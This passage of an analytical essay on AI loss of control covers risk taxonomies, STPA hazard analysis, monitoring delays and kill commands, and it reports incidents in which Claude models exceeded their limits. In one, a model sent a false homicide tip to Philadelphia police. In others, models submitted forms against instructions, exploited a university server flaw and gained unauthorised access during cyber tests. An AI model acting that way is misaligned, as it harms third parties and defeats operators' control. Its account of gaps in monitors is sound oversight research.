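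Stix and colleagues conclude that "loss of control" should not cover deviations, partly because no concrete scenario in the literature is that small. But they selected works that reflect on the future of AI, and people who write about that subject tend to describe disasters. The sample shows how those writers use the phrase, but it is weaker evidence that small failures are a different kind of event. Stix and colleagues also accept that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

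The second axis of their graph adds no information. The scenarios rarely describe how hard the harm would be to interrupt, so they used the same cost estimate for each scenario's persistence and severity, and all 12 points lie on a diagonal line. The graph could not distinguish a severe but brief event, such as a market crash that reverses within minutes, from an equally severe one that lasts. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure of both severity and persistence.

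They also don't estimate how likely any scenario is, so their taxonomy covers only the consequence half of risk. They do argue that society will very probably face a threat of losing control at some point, because competition will push people to give more capable systems more access to critical infrastructure. Eventually some system will have enough access to cause a disaster if it malfunctions or pursues the wrong goals. Even a system with the right goals could still malfunction. Like Scharre's claim that accidents are inevitable, this argument doesn't indicate when to expect the disaster.

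Whatever the answer, they recommend keeping AI out of some high-stakes settings, removing tools it does not need for its task, and granting it as few permissions as possible. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database cannot wipe it, even if it misunderstands its instructions.

### Persistence and correction time

Persistence measures how hard a harm is to interrupt, while correction time measures how long it takes to correct. The two usually rise together, but an easy correction can take a long time if nobody notices the problem. Replacing a thermostat's battery takes a minute, but the house may stay cold for a week while its owners are away. A quick correction can also be hard to accept. For example, a company might be able to stop a runaway AI system in seconds by cutting power to servers that hospitals depend on.

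Stix and colleagues define persistence to include the difficulty of stopping both the AI and any harmful process it has already started. Their definition therefore covers harm that continues after shutdown better than Scharre's account does. If an AI system released an engineered virus, switching off the system would not stop the virus from spreading. If correction time referred only to the system, it would end when the system was switched off.

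Correction time is easier to measure, however. A company can run an emergency drill and time how long its staff take to halt an agent. It has no comparable way to measure difficulty, which is presumably why Stix and colleagues used money instead.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites. In one case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and on 18 July the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the tip described seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described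 no suspect.

The operator was Anthropic, whose staff put the model to use, but its intent is less clear. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's account of the instructions, which barred Claude from buying things, opening or signing in to accounts, giving personal details or submitting "anything destructive", but did not forbid submitting forms. The tip was clearly a failure if the term covers anything the operator would not have accepted, and Anthropic itself calls the action unintended. Under a narrower definition, in which a failure must contradict an intention the operator actually had, the tip qualifies only if a false statement to homicide detectives counts as destructive.

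In a separate evaluation, the same model clearly contradicted an explicit instruction. Anthropic told it to fill in forms but stop before the final submission, and it submitted several, apparently because it expected another confirmation page.

Anthropic judged from the transcript that Claude was producing example content when it wrote the tip, and was not trying to deceive anyone. The police objected that the tip presented fabricated information as though it came from a person who knew about a homicide. Scharre's definition can be applied without settling what the model was trying to do, which is an advantage with poorly understood systems. METR's catalogue does require a judgment about intent, because it includes only cases in which an agent deliberately went against its user.

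Most of the other cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The company means that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. Stix and colleagues use the word in an unrelated sense. For example, when a university's online analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a security flaw in the university's server and used it to run the calculations there. The model did the task by means its operator would not have allowed. An operator's intent therefore has to include limits on the means as well as a goal, and people rarely write down all the limits.

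The false tip did little actual damage because the police website marked it as spam and it never reached investigators. Its damage potential was greater, since a more convincing tip might have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion onto an innocent person. Anthropic's description of the cases as having "minimal real-world impact" refers to actual damage. The spam filter belonged to the police, so the fact that the tip was stopped is not evidence that Anthropic had the model under control.

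Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called this delay, which they put at two months, "unacceptable". According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic shut down the automated test after the discovery and added a further check to future tests.

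Almost all of the correction time passed before anyone noticed the failure. How long the correction took depends on what counts as the failure. If the failure was one message, it ended when Claude clicked "submit", and the spam filter contained the harm. If it was a test that allowed Claude to send invented information to real organisations, it lasted until Anthropic ended the test. The longer period is more useful for assessing risk because the test could have produced more false messages at any time before it ended. The test was in effect fully autonomous for those weeks, since nobody was watching closely enough to intervene.

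SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would not have helped. The tip injured nobody, so it did not qualify as a loss of control under the law. Even if it had, the 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, and Anthropic told the police within nine days of discovering the tip. The deadline would not have led anyone to notice it sooner.

### Incidents without a denominator

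Calculating a failure rate from the false tip would require knowing how many web pages Claude visited during the test. Anthropic's summary of the October cases groups them into four categories but does not give the number of tasks behind them. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) reports that the company runs evaluation tasks hundreds to thousands of times, but this figure describes its general practice rather than the total for this test.

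A business that gave the model 100,000 similar tasks should expect about 100 false messages if the model sent one in 1,000 tasks, but would probably never see one if the rate was one in 10 million. Without the number of tasks, nobody can tell which rate is closer to the truth, or whether one Claude model is safer than another. It is also impossible to tell whether the company's changes to its training have worked, because fewer incidents next year might only mean fewer tests. METR's 44 cases also lack the number of tasks they came from.

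Anthropic had been more forthcoming about an earlier and more serious set of incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth among transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no others as serious.

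Three incidents in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is roughly 2,500 times lower, mostly because its denominator includes a huge number of transcripts in which Claude had no chance of breaking into anything. All four incidents happened in one outside partner's tests, which were connected to the internet by mistake while Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. For a company setting up a similar test, the best denominator would be the number of tests with that mistake, and the rate among them could be much higher than 1 in 47,000.

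### Losing control without a failure

Barrett and colleagues, drawing on the International AI Safety Report, distinguish active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system undermines the people in charge of it. In passive loss of control, which can take years, people stop overseeing the system in any meaningful way, perhaps because it works well or because they are too busy.

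Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company that uses an AI agent to write its own software might lose control of the agent through decisions that are each reasonable on their own but all weaken control. Managers grant the agent extra permissions, one exception at a time. Engineers delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The agent submits more and more code to the same number of reviewers, who read its explanation of each change before they read the change. Eventually the agent has written many of the tests that the company uses to check its work.

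Suppose the agent submits 200 changes a week, and one in 1,000 contains a dangerous error. Two reviewers have 24 minutes for each change and catch 90% of the errors, so about one a year gets through. Two years later the agent submits 4,000 changes a week. Its error rate is the same, but the reviewers have just over a minute for each change and catch 30% of the errors. Almost three dangerous errors get through every week, about 140 times as many as before.

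Scharre's definition of failure leaves out most of this case. It counts each dangerous error but not the decline in oversight, because the operators chose to grant the permissions and delete the rules, and the machine did nothing they did not intend. If the agent made no errors for two years, there would be no failure under this definition, but the company would still be in much greater danger than before. His idea of effective control fits the case better, because the operators have become less able to predict and correct the agent. In a risk assessment, the decline in oversight appears as a longer correction time.

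People disagree about whether passive loss of control is bad in itself. Barrett and colleagues cite the view that losing control of an AI system is a harm whatever happens next, because of its psychological effect on people. The more common view is that it is a hazard that may or may not lead to harm. This seems closer to how people treat other machines, since they don't mind losing control of a thermostat that works. But a householder can take back control by turning a dial, while a company whose engineers no longer understand their own software might be unable to, and might discover this only when it tried.

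### The case against failure probabilities

Carlucci and colleagues argue that the usual way of calculating risk does not work for loss of control. Analysts normally divide an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. But the paper argues that there is no established way to divide loss of control into steps, that no catastrophic case has ever occurred, and that tests of how readily a model will misbehave are still too immature to provide the probabilities.

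The lack of past catastrophes is only limited evidence that general-purpose AI is safe. People have used it widely for about four years, and by the failure-free rule, four years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about three every four years. Even that bound assumes that the systems and their uses have stayed the same, when both have clearly changed.

Barrett and colleagues add that older hazard analysis methods work best when an accident begins with a broken part and the machine does not learn or change. AI may not meet those conditions. Barrett and colleagues, like Carlucci and colleagues, therefore use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on Leveson's view that accidents result from inadequate control.

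An analyst using STPA begins with the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards, or states of the system, that could lead to them. The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, including the commands that each controller gives and the information it gets back. The analyst then goes through each command and asks when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

- Nobody gives the command when it is necessary.
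- Someone gives it when it is harmful.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe command could come about. None of this requires a probability.

### One hazard worked through

Carlucci and colleagues applied the method to an imaginary AI company based on public documents from real ones. One hazard they identified is that the safeguards do not match what the AI model can do, which could lead to the theft of company secrets or the loss of human control over the company's software.

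They derive two requirements from the hazard. The safeguards must always match or exceed the model's abilities. If the safeguards fall short, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model.

In the paper's diagram, a safety team oversees the software engineers and the AI agent, and both the engineers and the agent can change the company's code. One of the team's commands is to "kill" an instance of the agent, meaning shut down one running copy. The command is unsafe if it comes after the agent has done the damage.

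They give two ways this could happen even if no part is broken. The safety team may realise it needs to stop the agent but have to wait for the company's approval procedure, or a warning in the monitoring system may reach the team late.

The second problem looks serious for the monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI have described, which reviews an agent's work after a session ends. A human review may follow about 30 minutes later. Some sessions last a whole day. If an agent did something dangerous in the first hour of an eight-hour session, a person might first see it seven and a half hours later, when no copy would still be running to shut down. Faster human review could shorten that delay by at most half an hour. A company would do better to check the agent's actions during the session, or to hold risky changes until someone has approved them.

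The same research found a gap in the public documents that affects the deciding stage of a correction. The documents name someone with authority to let staff use a new model before a full audit is complete, but no one with authority to pause or restrict a model already in use. Companies may have such a person without saying so publicly.

STPA also has limits. Different analysts may draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues do not rank the hazards they found, because they lack data on how often each might occur and how bad it would be. A company with money to fix three hazards out of 50 would get little help from such a list in choosing which three. Barrett and colleagues analysed only a simple arrangement with one controller, and leave open whether the method would work for an AI system much more intelligent than the people controlling it.

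### The reply from risk modellers

Other researchers think probabilities should still be stated when data are scarce, but carefully. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapt methods from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers also assess disasters that have hardly ever happened. Assessors using their method trace paths from a system's abilities to harm in society, place the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

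This answers part of the objection. A broad band is an honest way to express a vague degree of belief. Also, a company that releases a model has in effect already judged the chance of disaster low enough. If it writes down its estimate, other people can challenge that estimate.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith showed that it is possible to divide a loss-of-control scenario into steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 as the product of six probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. They run from whether it becomes feasible to build sufficiently powerful AI agents to whether such agents would permanently disempower humanity and whether that would be an existential catastrophe:

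0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The result is about 5%, but it is very sensitive to the inputs. It would be 1.6% if every estimate were ten percentage points lower, and almost 13% if every estimate were ten points higher, with the last one capped at 100%. Carlsmith later raised the overall figure to more than 10%. Such a calculation is useful for finding which step two people disagree about, but it would be a poor basis for a rule that allowed a risk of 2% and prohibited one of 3%.

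The two camps share at least one researcher. Jakub Kryś co-wrote the June 2026 paper by Carlucci and colleagues and also helped build a quantitative model of cyberattacks that use AI. That model could draw on a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of records. Neither exists for loss of control, so the dispute is mainly about that risk.

STPA can also be used with probabilities, which help to rank the scenarios it finds. Suppose the imaginary company runs 10,000 agent sessions a month and believes that one in 100,000 will go badly wrong. If the kill command comes too late in eight of every ten such sessions, the company should expect about one serious loss a year. The one-in-100,000 figure is little better than a guess, but the company can measure how often the command comes too late by planting fake dangerous sessions and timing its staff. If automatic holds reduced that rate from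 eight in ten to one in ten, expected losses would fall by seven-eighths, whatever the true chance of a session going wrong. The main weakness of the drills is that a real agent might try to avoid the monitors, which a planted session would not do unless its designers made it.

Carlucci and colleagues want companies to track figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the agent's permissions. Tracking these would reveal a gradual loss of control that a single inspection could miss. They suggest that companies publish only summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because an attacker could also use an exact response time to work out how long they had.
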